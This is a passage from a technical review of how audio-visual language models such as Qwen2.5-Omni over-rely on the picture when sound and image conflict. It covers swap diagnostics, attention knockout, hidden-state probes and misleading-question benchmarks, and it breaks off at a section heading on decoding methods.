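The first part is the benefit lost by removing the true streams. The second is the harm from adding the random ones, compared with providing no audio or video. The table applies this split to the study's two datasets, MELD and IEMOCAP, with the last two columns in percentage points.

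| Model and collection | Text only (%) | True audio and video (%) | Random audio and video (%) | Lost benefit | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MELD | 61.9 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni, MELD | 36.6 | 36.6 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| MiniCPM-o, MELD | 43.1 | 44.5 | 41.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, IEMOCAP | 49.8 | 50.4 | 45.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni, IEMOCAP | 46.3 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
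| MiniCPM-o, IEMOCAP | 45.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

Replacing the true audio and video with random streams lowered accuracy in every row, and two further random pairings gave the same result. For Qwen2.5-Omni, most of the loss was a drop below its text-only accuracy, because the true streams had barely helped it. MiniCPM-o on IEMOCAP also lost accuracy with random streams, but still did slightly better than with text alone. That small advantage is uncertain because it depends partly on how one counts cases where the model gave no usable answer.

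A lower score with a mismatched stream doesn't always come from the mismatch itself. Given text and true audio but no video, Baichuan-Omni scored 40.7% on MELD. Adding a random video reduced this to 33.1%, but adding the true video also reduced it, to 36.6%. The true video therefore caused a drop more than half as large as the random one did. Separating the effect of the mismatch from the effect of adding any video requires comparing the random video with both no video and the true video.

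A stream can also change many answers without being useful. Replacing only the audio changed about 15% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on MELD, although the true audio and video together improved its accuracy by only about one point.

Some changed answers may also not be mistakes. The correct label is always the emotion of the original line. With random audio and video, the face and voice come from someone else and may express a different emotion, so a model that reports this emotion is following two of its three inputs. On MELD, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy with random audio was 7.6 points lower when the audio came from a line with a different emotion than when the emotion was the same, so the model was apparently responding partly to the emotion in the wrong audio. However, Kim and colleagues replaced whole spoken lines, so the effect could come from the words as well as the tone of voice.

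### Is it reasonable to trust the picture?

Since sound and picture nearly always match in ordinary video, it can make sense for a model with poor hearing to trust the picture. Suppose that a share $m$ of clips have matching sound and that a model identifies a sound correctly with probability $r$. The picture clearly shows a bell, but the sound seems to be a dog. Either the sound really is a bell and the model has misheard it, or the clip is mismatched and the model has heard a dog correctly. If mistakes and mismatches are spread evenly over the other categories, the odds are

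$$\frac{P(\text{bell sound})}{P(\text{dog sound})} = \frac{m(1-r)}{(1-m)r}$$

With $m = 0.99$ and $r = 0.6$, a bell is 66 times as likely as a dog. The ratio is above 1, and the picture is the better guide, whenever matching clips are more common than correct identifications ($m > r$). Half of the clips in MMA-Bench are mismatched, so $m$ is only 0.5 and the same model would be right more often if it followed the sound. But training on ordinary video does little to prepare a model for so many mismatches.

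The same calculation also shows that the argument fails when sounds are easy to tell apart. A dog and a church bell sound nothing alike, so a model that recognizes sounds well should almost never confuse them. If $r$ is 0.999, a dog becomes about ten times as likely as a bell, even though mismatches are still rare. People recognized nearly all the subjects in OMD-Bench by sound. If a model's sound recognition is too unreliable to use in such cases, following the picture may be sensible, but the poor recognition is still a fault.

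Several results also don't look like a sensible weighing of evidence. A model that combined its inputs well would not, on average, do worse when given more correct information. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni apparently named sounds more accurately with silence than with the actual sound, and Baichuan-Omni recognized emotions less accurately when given the true video. Conflicting inputs should also lower a model's confidence, but Gemini 2.5's confidence barely fell in OMD-Bench. In C3PO, models often followed a false narrator over a clear view of the event, which is hard to explain as favoring the more reliable stream.

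Answering with the expected sound is also a practical problem, because people often ask about a soundtrack when they can't tell from the picture what is on it. They may want to know whether an alarm is going off outside the frame or whether an engine in view is running. A model that answers this way will be wrong about the unusual clips, which are often the reason for asking.

A model should therefore account for each stream's relevance to the question as well as its reliability. *CAD* (2026), which adjusts a model's answers during generation, accounts for both. Removing its weight for audio relevance lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on *AVHBench*, mainly on questions about sounds.

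## A two-by-two swap that measures the pull of each stream

The audio-following rate counts final answers, so it misses any influence too weak to change one. Ma and Lin introduced the Factorized Modality Diagnostic in September 2026. It uses still images with sound and measures how far each stream moves a model toward "yes" or "no", even when the answer stays the same.

Ma and Lin start with two real samples that share a question but have different correct answers. If the question is "Is there a cello sound?", one sample might show a cellist with cello music and the other a trumpeter with trumpet music. They call the sample whose answer is "yes" the own item and the other its partner. They then pair each sample's images with each sample's sound, which gives four combinations.

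| | Own audio | Partner audio |
|---|---|---|
| Own image | $m_{oo}$ | $m_{ox}$ |
| Partner image | $m_{xo}$ | $m_{xx}$ |

Each $m$ is an answer margin, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

$$m = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

A positive margin favors "yes". At a margin of 1, "yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no", and at 3 it is about 20 times as likely. The audio effect $E_A$ is the difference between the margins with the own audio and with the partner's, averaged over both images. The image effect $E_V$ is the same comparison for the images:

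$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{oo} - m_{ox}) + (m_{xo} - m_{xx})\right]$$

$$E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{oo} - m_{xo}) + (m_{ox} - m_{xx})\right]$$

The interaction $\psi$ shows whether the effect of one stream depends on the other:

$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{oo} - m_{xo}) - (m_{ox} - m_{xx})\right]$$

Finally, the Shortcut Index is the image's share of the two effects:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

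Ma and Lin calculate the index for each question, normally from two pairs of samples, and then average it over questions. The index should be 0 for a question about sound, because the image should not affect the answer, and 1 for a question about the picture.

### An invented example

Suppose a model produces these margins for the cello question. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Audio | Margin | Model's answer | Correct answer |
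|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellist (own) | Cello (own) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cellist (own) | Trumpet (partner) | 1 | Yes | No |
| Trumpeter (partner) | Cello (own) | −1 | No | Yes |
| Trumpeter (partner) | Trumpet (partner) | −3 | No | No |

Changing the audio moves the margin by 2 whichever image is present, and changing the image moves it by 4 whichever audio is present. The formulas give

$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 2) = 2, \qquad E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 4) = 4, \qquad \psi = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 4) = 0$$

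and an index of $4/(2+4) \approx 0.67$. The model does use the audio, but both mismatched clips get the answer that fits the image.

A general preference for "yes" doesn't change the index. Adding 2 to every margin gives 5, 3, 1 and −1, which leaves both effects and the index of 0.67 unchanged. But the model now says "yes" to the trumpeter with cello music, so it follows the audio on one mismatched clip and the image on the other. Its audio-following rate is 50%, the same as that of a model that always says "yes".

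### Why swapping one stream is not enough

In the example, replacing only the audio of the cellist clip lowers the margin from 3 to 1. A model that strongly defaults to "yes" and doesn't use the image could show the same drop. Its margins might be 3 and 1 whether the image shows the cellist or the trumpeter. Its index would then be 0 instead of 0.67, but this difference would show up only if the image were changed.

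Comparing the two original samples doesn't help either, because both streams change at once. The difference between their margins is always the sum of the two effects:

$$m_{oo} - m_{xx} = E_A + E_V$$

In the example this sum is 6, which would fit an audio effect of 6 and an image effect of 0 just as well.

Swapping the audio and the image separately can still mislead if both swaps start from the same clip. In another invented model, either a cello sound or a visible cellist is nearly enough for a "yes". Its margins are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and −3, in the same order as before. Replacing only one stream of the cellist clip lowers the margin by just 0.5, so neither stream seems to matter much. But each stream's effect is 3 when averaged over both versions of the other stream, and the interaction is −2.5. Calculating these values requires the fourth combination, in which both streams are replaced.

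Ma and Lin found a milder version of this pattern in real models. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the image effect on sound questions was 1.68 and the interaction was −0.48. Replacing the image lowered the margin by about 1.20 when the audio supported "yes" and by about 2.16 when it supported "no". Editing only the "yes" samples would have underestimated the average image effect by more than a quarter.

Hessel and Lee (2020) had earlier crossed inputs in this way with images and text. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, they ran classifiers on every combination of the texts and images in a dataset, including mismatched ones. They used the results to remove the interaction from each prediction and keep only the separate contributions of text and image. On seven tasks not balanced to require both inputs, this often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. They were testing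 whether a model combined its inputs at all, whereas Ma and Lin compare the influence of an input that should matter with that of one that shouldn't.

### Results on questions about music

The samples came from MUSIC-AVQA. Ma and Lin kept questions with at least two samples answered "yes" and two answered "no", which left 387 of 2,521 candidates. They used about a third of these for development and held back the rest for a final test. The table shows development results for 65 questions about sound and 27 about the picture.

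HumanOmniV2 is an open reasoning model that other researchers made by training Qwen2.5-Omni first on example responses and then with rewards. Ma and Lin made the starting model themselves by training Qwen2.5-Omni on a revised set of the same examples. MiniCPM-o 2.6 belongs to a different model family.

| Model | Audio effect, sound questions | Image effect, sound questions | Index, sound questions (ideal 0) | Index, picture questions (ideal 1) |
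|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Starting model | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

On questions about sound, the image influenced these models about as much as the audio did. Other prompts and an earlier version of the starting model gave values between 0.42 and 0.57. So the shortcut was present before post-training, and neither training on examples nor training with rewards removed it. The evidence on training stages comes only from the Qwen family, because Ma and Lin tested MiniCPM-o without further training at this point.

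The question did affect how the models weighted the image and audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's image effect was 5.01 on picture questions, three times its value on sound questions. Its audio effect was almost the same for both kinds, at 1.57 and 1.64, so the model apparently didn't give the audio more weight when the question was about sound.

Pure noise would also produce an index near one-half, because the image's share of the two effects' absolute sizes would average 0.5 if both effects varied randomly around zero. To check for this, Ma and Lin randomly reassigned the images and sounds to other questions 1,000 times. The average effects then centered on zero, far from the observed ones. The averages in the table also support the conclusion without the index, since the two effects are similar in size in every row.

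For everyday sounds, the audio had a larger effect than the image, though the image still had a clear one. On 104 questions from AVQA that ask whether an object is the main source of sound, the index was 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.30 for HumanOmniV2 and 0.39 for the starting model. Everyday sounds may be easier for these models to tell apart than instruments, so the finding of roughly equal influence shouldn't be extended beyond music.

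Ma and Lin also had the starting model write full responses to 510 mismatched clips from the held-back sound questions. Its answers followed the audio in 42.8% of cases and the image in 56.6%, and the remaining 0.6% were unusable. Random guessing would follow each stream half the time, so this is a moderate lean toward the image. The model was also weak at the task itself. On matched clips from the development questions, it gave the correct "yes" or "no" answer a higher probability than the wrong one only 64% of the time.

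A different method gives a similar balance on the same dataset. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information about a model's answer comes only from the video, only from the audio, from either one, or from the two together. On questions about sound, the video-only part was 0.71 and the audio-only part 0.69 for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model. The audio-only part was somewhat larger in the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni and in VITA-1.5. Removing the sound lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 55.2% to 42.1%, so the sound was still useful.

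### Why a reward for correct answers leaves the shortcut in place

The reward training in these experiments uses GRPO, which has the model write several responses to the same prompt and then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On natural clips, a response that identifies a cello by sight earns the same reward as one that identifies it by sound, so the reward does not favor listening, however long training runs.

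Listening can earn a model more reward only on clips where the picture and the sound lead to different answers. MUSIC-AVQA contains some. Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios*, made about a fifth of the videos synthetically by combining visible objects and sounds in different ways. Even so, Lin (2026) reports in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* that Qwen2-VL, which takes no audio, correctly answered 85.6% of the questions that involve counting sounds. A model that recognizes instruments by ear less reliably than that would earn more reward on these questions by relying on the picture.

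Lin also tested VideoLLaMA2 with altered soundtracks on about 1,800 questions of all types. The model scored 82.1% with the original sound, 80.9% with silence and 77.5% with another video's sound. The drop with another video's sound shows that the model uses its audio input, but a reward based on correct answers would hardly change if the sound were removed. VideoLLaMA2's training data included MUSIC-AVQA, which may have made the picture unusually informative for it.

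Gains on audio-only tests can also owe little to better audio understanding. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO on questions about recordings, then tested it with and without the audio. They attributed much of the improvement to better reasoning over text. Training on a text-only dataset also improved performance on the audio tests.

Ma and Lin tried several rewards in runs of 1,000 steps. When they rewarded only correct answers and the right format, the index barely moved (+0.003), and the image effect grew about twice as much as the audio effect. They then added a judge that scored the model's own description of the image and the sound. All three judge designs tested on the full set of 65 sound questions increased the image effect. Results for a fourth design, tested on 31 questions, were inconclusive.

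One judge graded the descriptions directly. Its visual and audio scores counted equally, but it awarded the visual score about three times as often, so the reward favored descriptions of the picture. Two other judges had a model answer the question from the description alone. This method can't detect an invented sound on a natural clip, because "a cello is playing" leads to the correct answer whether the describing model heard the cello or guessed it from the picture.

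These increases were small, and the largest change in the index was 0.019, with the judge that graded descriptions. The evidence that the rewards failed to remove the shortcut is therefore stronger than the evidence that some of them made it worse. Ma and Lin had more success with DMC-Repair, which trains the model on the mismatched combinations.

### Still images and one-word answers

A still image leaves out movement, which can be strong evidence about sound. A moving bow suggests that a cello is audible, but a single frame may not show whether the musician is playing. Video could therefore have a stronger effect than a still image, or a more accurate one on natural clips. Fang and colleagues found a similar balance with video, which suggests that the main result doesn't depend on still frames. However, their method also relies on approximations, such as replacing one stream's tokens with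 random noise.

The questions are narrow too. MUSIC-AVQA covers 22 instruments, and its 45,867 questions follow 33 templates with 42 possible answers. The diagnostic uses only the yes-or-no questions, so it can't show whether a model would mention a cello in an open description, or which of several sounds it would leave out.

The margins may also differ from those in a full response, because Ma and Lin normally measured them before the model had written anything. When they repeated the measurement on the starting model after it had written its own reasoning, the index rose from 0.55 to 0.61. However, the model wrote that reasoning for the item's own image and audio, and Ma and Lin used the same text for all four combinations. If the text already pointed to an answer, changing the image or audio afterward may have had little effect.

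In a further check, Ma and Lin took four responses to each of 179 prompts and recalculated the answer margins with different images and sounds, leaving the written text unchanged. The margins hardly changed, because the text largely determined the answer. In a full response, the picture may therefore have most of its influence while the model writes its description and reasoning, which the direct measurement skips.

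## Attention and hidden states when sound and picture conflict

Ma and Lin's swaps measure how strongly sound and picture each affect an answer, but not what happens to the sound inside the model. When a model describes a helicopter but not the children's voices on the soundtrack, it may have failed to recognize the voices or recognized them and left them out. In April 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures by measuring the same clips in several ways, mostly with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni.

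### Descriptions of swapped clips

The test used 250 matched and 250 swapped clips from AudioCaps. Each swapped clip combined a video with a soundtrack whose caption had little in common with the picture, and only the least similar pairs were kept, to make the conflict sharp. In one pair, the video shows a bird perched on a wire with its beak open, while the soundtrack is a man talking over running water.

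The prompt asked for a description of what could be seen and heard. A language model then compared the description of the sound with the human captions and scored it from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 60% on matched clips and 23% on swapped ones. The language model's scores agreed well with those of two human raters (rank correlation 0.82), though the raters also worked from the written captions and did not watch the clips.

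As in MMA-Bench, swapping the soundtrack replaces a helpful picture with a misleading one, and the two scores don't separate the effect of losing the first from that of adding the second. The clips are also more extreme than most. On *AVHBench* questions about sound, Selvakumar and colleagues report 75.6% accuracy with the picture and 73.0% without it, so the picture did no harm on balance on these questions.

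### Sound words in the audio tokens

To find out whether the model had registered the swapped sounds at all, the researchers examined its hidden states, the vectors that represent each token at each layer. A technique called the logit lens takes the step that normally produces the logits for the next word and applies it to any token $i$ at any layer $l$:

$$z_i^{(l)} = W_U h_i^{(l)} + b$$

The word with the highest score gives a rough idea of what the vector represents.

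The audio tokens decoded to meaningful words mainly in the last five layers. These included "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", some in Chinese. Sound sources were more common than actions such as "typing", and qualities such as "rock music" were rare. The judge found 61.4% of the sounds in the human captions among these words. Two other models showed the same pattern on swapped clips. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% on the decoded words and 22.1% on its written descriptions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

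If the picture shows a dog chasing a chicken and an audio token decodes to "keyboard", the word almost certainly came from the soundtrack. These models therefore encode many of the sounds their descriptions omit.

However, the 61.4% and 23% scores count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much goes unused. The score for decoded words is recall, the share of real sounds found, so wrong words don't lower it, whereas the score for descriptions penalizes invented sounds. In one example from the judge's instructions, a description that correctly reports an engine but adds wind scores 0.80, although its recall would be 100%.

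The decoded words also have many more chances to match. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a ten-second clip yields about 1,250 words from the last five layers alone, while a description mentions a handful of sounds. Checking the decoded words against the captions of unrelated clips would show how often such a long list matches by chance. Scoring differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the researchers also found clips where the sound appeared in the decoded words but not in the description.

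### Attention weights are not influence

Selvakumar and colleagues also tracked which tokens the model attended to while it wrote. In each layer, attention gives the token at position $i$ a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ offers and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on it. The weights add up to 1.

In roughly the first six layers, 40–50% of the attention from the words of the description went to audio tokens. That share then dropped to nearly zero, while attention to video tokens rose to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. The text of the prompt received most of the attention throughout.

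The sound can still matter after the early layers, even where its attention weights are low, because a token's contribution also depends on $v_j$ and information from the audio may already have moved into other tokens. When the researchers blocked attention to the audio in the final layers, where the weights were close to zero, the descriptions of swapped sounds lost up to half their score. Attention weights alone therefore do not show how much the sound matters, and the same caution applies to the attention shifts that Chen and colleagues reported for MMA-Bench.

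### Blocking the picture in the late layers

That blocking experiment, called attention knockout, adds minus infinity to the raw attention scores between chosen tokens before the model turns them into weights, which makes those weights zero. If the output changes, the blocked connection influenced it. Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the tokens being generated from attending to either the audio or the video, in windows of nine layers, and asked the model to describe the sound and the picture separately.

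| Clips | Blocked stream | Score for the picture | Score for the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Audio | Little change | About 10% lower |
| Matched | Video | About 10% lower | About 10% lower |
| Swapped | Audio | Little change | Up to 50% lower |
| Swapped | Video | About 40% lower | About 50% higher |

The last row is the most important. When the picture was blocked in the final layers, the model described the swapped sounds much better, although the soundtrack and the model's weights were unchanged. So the model could use information about the sound that it had left out when the picture was available. Blocking the audio on matched clips did little harm, presumably because the model could still infer the sound from the picture.

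The researchers write that the score approached the level for matched clips. A 50% improvement on 23% would give only about 35%, and recovering half of the lost 37 points would give about 42%, both well below the 60% for matched clips. The starting score may have been higher in this test because the prompt asked only about sound. Blocking the picture seems to have restored much of the lost performance, but not all of it.

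One of their examples also makes the effect look clearer than it is. When a video of a dog chasing a chicken was paired with the sound of typing, VideoLLaMA described barking. It correctly reported the typing once the researchers blocked the picture, but they had also changed the prompt from "describe what you see and hear" to "describe what you hear", which could have helped by itself.

Among the other models, VideoLLaMA 2.1 improved greatly on swapped clips, and MiniCPM-o improved less. MiniCPM-o also described sounds better without the picture on matched clips, where the picture should have helped. Knockout also has the side effect of increasing the weight on everything other than the video, including the audio, because the weights must still add up to 1.

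### Comparison with a model that takes no sound

To look for the source of the bias, Selvakumar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes pictures and text but no audio. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the audio. For each token of its answer, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same video and prompt, along with the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly it ranked Qwen2.5-Omni's next token. Of the tokens describing sounds, Qwen2.5-VL ranked 66% first and 85% in its top three.

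In the helicopter clip, the words about the helicopter's sound were Qwen2.5-VL's top predictions. Qwen2.5-Omni also attended strongly to the part of the frame showing the helicopter while generating those words. The words about a child speaking ranked lower in Qwen2.5-VL, as expected for words that depended on the soundtrack.

The 85% overstates how much of the content came from the picture. Qwen2.5-VL received the preceding words, and after "the sound of a helicopter" a word like "flying" is easy to predict. The figure also covers matched clips, in which the picture does predict the sound, so a separate figure for the swapped clips would be more informative.

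The similarity also doesn't prove that Qwen2.5-Omni inherited its bias. Two models could give similar answers because they trained on similar data, or because each learned that visible objects usually make their usual sounds. InternOmni is a better test case because its training started from the weights of the vision-language model InternVL. In that comparison, 71% of the sound tokens ranked first in InternVL's predictions and only 10% fell outside the top three. Even so, the comparison can't separate what InternOmni inherited from what it learned later. The researchers offer inheritance only as a possible explanation.

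### The route to a multiple-choice answer

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different account of the late layers. It also mainly tests the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, but with four-option questions about people talking in videos, such as who speaks just before someone opens a notebook.

Attention from the answer position to the video jumped at layer 31, near the end of the network. Most of it went to a few tokens with unusually large vectors, generally the first in a frame. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks because they attract a lot of attention without contributing much content. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked all text tokens from attending to the audio or video from layer 31 onward, accuracy only changed from 42.2% to 42.5%, so these large attention weights had almost no effect on the result.

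They then used knockout in windows of seven layers to trace how information reached the answer. In the early and middle layers, video frames exchanged information with one another and, for some tasks, with the audio. Both streams then passed information to the question tokens, which passed it to the answer in the late layers. Blocking the direct path from the streams to the answer position made little difference. Deleting all the audio and video tokens after layer 26, and most of the question tokens after layer 29, changed accuracy on the speaker questions by about a point at most.

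How much the audio and video each contributed depended on the task. Both contributed to answers about what someone said. For a question about who speaks most quietly, the video contributed most. This isn't necessarily a visual bias, because the options identified people by appearance, such as "the man with glasses".

Both studies find that much processing happens before sound and picture affect the output. They differ on whether the two streams still matter in the last layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the late influence in the captioning study may reflect attention to sinks. That could explain the high attention weights on video, but it explains the knockout results less well, because blocking the video changed the content of the descriptions.

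The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so the model can gather the relevant evidence in the question's tokens before it has to produce a single letter. The prompt "Describe what you hear" gives no such list, and a model that writes dozens of words may need to attend to the clip again for each new detail. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that captioning may use other routes. They also ran their knockouts on unedited clips and only on questions the model had answered correctly, so they did not observe cases where the picture caused a wrong answer. Repeating the test with swapped soundtracks, which they propose as future work, would show whether the picture interferes earlier when the answer is a single letter.

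### Questions that contradict the clip

A model can also fail to act on a conflict between the clip and the user's question. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with IMAVB, a benchmark of 500 unedited movie scenes lasting one to five minutes. Each scene has four questions, two about something visible and two about something audible. One question in each pair takes only correct details for granted, and the other includes one false detail.

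In one scene, a man wears a maroon polo shirt and a woman in a red dress stands in a doorway. The ordinary visual question mentions the maroon shirt and asks for the color of the dress. The misleading version says the shirt is blue. The misleading audio question mentions a loud drumbeat instead of a delicate string melody and asks what a man says. Every question has four possible answers, plus one option stating that a visual detail in the question is wrong and another stating that an audio detail is wrong. The researchers watched every clip and checked all 2,000 questions.

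| Percent correct | Ordinary visual questions | Ordinary audio questions | False visual detail rejected | False audio detail rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

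Seven of the eight open models rarely rejected a false detail. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected false details far more often, but they also rejected correct questions, which lowered their scores on ordinary questions. The order of the answer options also affected how often models rejected false details. The two rejection options came last in these results. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled all six options, Video-SALMONN 2 went from rejecting none of the false audio details to rejecting 15.9% of them.

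Choosing "red" for the dress isn't an unreasonable answer to the misleading question, since the dress is red and the shirt doesn't affect the answer. The researchers therefore also asked directly whether the question's description was accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 95.4% of the correct visual descriptions and 94.2% of the false ones, so its answers hardly depended on the clip. When the same prompt also asked for a short explanation, the model rejected most descriptions, accepting only 17.6% of the correct ones and 7.8% of the false ones.

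Removing the sound or the picture had mixed effects. Without sound, Qwen2.5-Omni, Video-SALMONN 2 and Baichuan-Omni rejected 5 to 6 percentage points more of the false visual details, while MiniCPM-o rejected 4 points fewer. Without the picture, Qwen3-Omni rejected 14 points more of the false audio details and MiniCPM-o 6 points fewer. Most of the other models hardly changed, but they had rejected almost no false audio details to begin with, so interference would have been hard to detect. Qwen3-Omni may have improved because the picture had interfered, or because it rejects more questions of any kind when the picture is missing. Its accuracy on ordinary audio questions without the picture would help to distinguish these explanations.

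### Probes and the clues in the wording

To find out whether the models had registered the false details, Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on their hidden states, leaving the models themselves unchanged. Each of these classifiers takes the vector $h$ of the last input token at one layer and estimates the probability that the question is misleading:

$$P(\text{misleading} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + c)$$

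The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training determines $w$ and $c$. If the probe succeeds on videos outside its training data, the vector contains information that separates the two kinds of question. That doesn't mean the model uses this information, or that the information comes from the clip.

The second point matters because a language model wrote the false details, and their wording can reveal that they are false. One misleading question mentions a "synthesised electronic music loop reminiscent of 1950s jazz club", which sounds odd even to someone who hasn't heard the clip. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on the text of the questions alone. They also removed the hidden-state features that best predicted a numerical summary of the text, then retrained the probes. The table gives the range for seven open models.

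| Accuracy (%) | Visual details | Audio details |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Question text, sentence vectors | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| Question text, word frequencies | 73.4 | 71.4 |
| Hidden states | 78.8–83.4 | 66.7–70.4 |
| Hidden states, text features removed | 76.7–80.7 | 65.0–69.5 |

For visual details, the probes beat both text classifiers. Even after text features were removed, they beat the better one by about 3 to 7 points, so the models seem to encode some of the mismatch between the question and the picture. For audio details, these probes all did worse than the word-frequency classifier. They did better than the sentence-vector classifier, so the models may still encode a mismatch with the sound, but the wording of the questions could explain the whole result.

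The study also reports probe accuracies of up to 86%, but on an easier comparison with twice as many ordinary questions as misleading ones, where always choosing "ordinary" would score 67%. An eighth model, Baichuan-Omni, reached nearly 100% at its second layer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to easily separable output from its encoders, which is doubtful because both versions of a question use the same clip. An artifact in how the questions were processed seems more likely.

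The lower figures for sound don't necessarily mean the models handle sound worse. The false audio details, such as a style of music, are often more abstract than the visual ones, such as the color of a shirt, and may be harder to verify.

### Feeding the probe's estimate back into the answer

Nguyen and colleagues next tested whether the information in the hidden states could improve the answers. They trained a slightly larger probe on a quarter of the questions and used its estimate $P$ to raise the logits of the two rejection options. Leaving out a correction for a preference between those two options, the new logit is

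$$L' = L + \sigma\big(\gamma(P^{p} - \alpha)\big)\,(s\Delta + \delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the lead of the best ordinary option over the better rejection option, and the researchers tuned $\gamma$, $p$, $\alpha$, $s$ and $\delta$ for each model. Suppose an ordinary option leads by 4, the $\sigma$ term is 0.5, $s$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 5. The increase is then $0.5 \times (4 + 5) = 4.5$, just enough to put a rejection option first. The method needs only one run of the model, whereas contrastive decoding typically needs a second run on a degraded input.

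On average, the eight open models rejected about 54% of false details, up from about 11%, but their accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. When the researchers limited each model's accuracy loss on ordinary questions to 3 points, the models rejected 29% of the false details.

These gains show that a moderately accurate signal can improve the models' answers, but not that the signal came from the clip. For seven of the eight models, this probe was right about 70–72% of the time, roughly as often as the classifier that used only word frequencies. A useful control would be to feed that classifier's output into the same formula, which might produce a similar gain. Nguyen and colleagues say that for most models the adjustment shifts answers toward rejection without improving perception.

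The unadjusted answers also contained a trace of the signal. Among the seven models that rarely rejected anything, the correct rejection option ranked second on 23% of the misleading questions. It ranked second on 15% of the ordinary versions, and a random ranking would put it second 17% of the time.

### How well each cause is supported

The names of many sounds can be decoded from the audio tokens of current open models, so a complete failure to encode sound can't explain their errors. Some sounds do seem to get lost early, however. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, had models describe their inputs before answering, with the original sound and picture still available. In one comparison, the models' own descriptions of the audio raised accuracy from 35% by up to 8 points, and correct descriptions raised it by 13. The first gain suggests that the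 models had recognized information they weren't using, and the 5-point difference suggests that their own descriptions had missed something.

The benefit also depended on the kind of sound. When the larger Qwen2.5-Omni described the inputs before answering, its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 52.5% on questions about speech, but only from 51.0% to 51.7% on questions about sound events such as barking and engines. The smaller version gained 9 points on sound events. Unused information may therefore explain less of the larger model's trouble with sound events than of its trouble with speech. An and colleagues do not establish the root cause of the imbalance.

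There is clear evidence that models fall back on default answers to yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-Omni switched from accepting nearly every description to rejecting most of them on the same clips, so the clips can't easily explain the change. But a default "true" can't explain why a free description mentions a helicopter, because a default answer doesn't supply that detail.

For such descriptions, the knockout results make it likely that the picture overrides sounds the model has encoded. Studies of other kinds of conflict support this interpretation. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave audio language models a spoken sentence and a written one that contradicted it, with two possible answers. They then disabled the parts of the model most important for processing the text. The share of answers that followed the speech rose from 18–44% to 67–95%, depending on the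 model and the type of sentence. Models that were only guessing would have followed the speech about 50% of the time, so these models must have been using it. In models that take images and text, *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) distinguishes attention heads that drive this kind of error from heads that resist it.

It is less certain where in the network the override happens. Yan and colleagues, who tested models on conflicting text, images and sound, trained probes to predict which input a model's answer would follow. The probes succeeded only from the middle-to-late layers onward. That fits a late decision, but probes that predict a model's own choice should do better near the output wherever the decision happens. The direct evidence that a picture suppresses a sound in the last layers comes from captions by a few open models, mostly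 about environmental sounds. Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on proprietary models such as Gemini because they don't have access to the hidden states.

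## Changing how the answer is generated

When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the picture in a model's last layers, its descriptions of the sound improved, so the model had information it wasn't using. Several research groups have tried to recover such information without retraining. They run the model more than once on the same question, with different parts of the clip, and combine the results. Most use contrastive decoding, which compares the model's scores on the full input with its scores on a degraded version.

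### Subtracting the scores for a degraded input

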